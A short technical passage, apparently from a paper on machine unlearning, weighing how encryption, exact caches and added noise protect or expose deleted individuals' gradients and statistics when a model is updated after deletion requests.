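Someone must hold the key to decrypt the result, and that person may learn a great deal from it. If a contractor subtracts RELOAD's gradients in encrypted form and returns the difference, the key holder decrypts the forget set's gradient. If only one person asked for deletion, the key holder sees that person's gradient, as they would without encryption. Having the contractor finish the update and return only the new model is safer, but this requires the slowest encrypted calculations.

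Encryption also doesn't change the published models, because the operator uses the encrypted statistics correctly to update them. Comparing exact versions of the models can therefore still reveal a deleted person's correction vector or a secret Gram matrix.

An operator can combine the two approaches by encrypting an exact cache and adding noise only to the models it publishes. Deletions then stay accurate, and the noise only has to limit what outsiders can learn from those models. However, anyone who obtains both the cache and its key has the exact statistics, with no noise to protect the people whose records were used to compute them.
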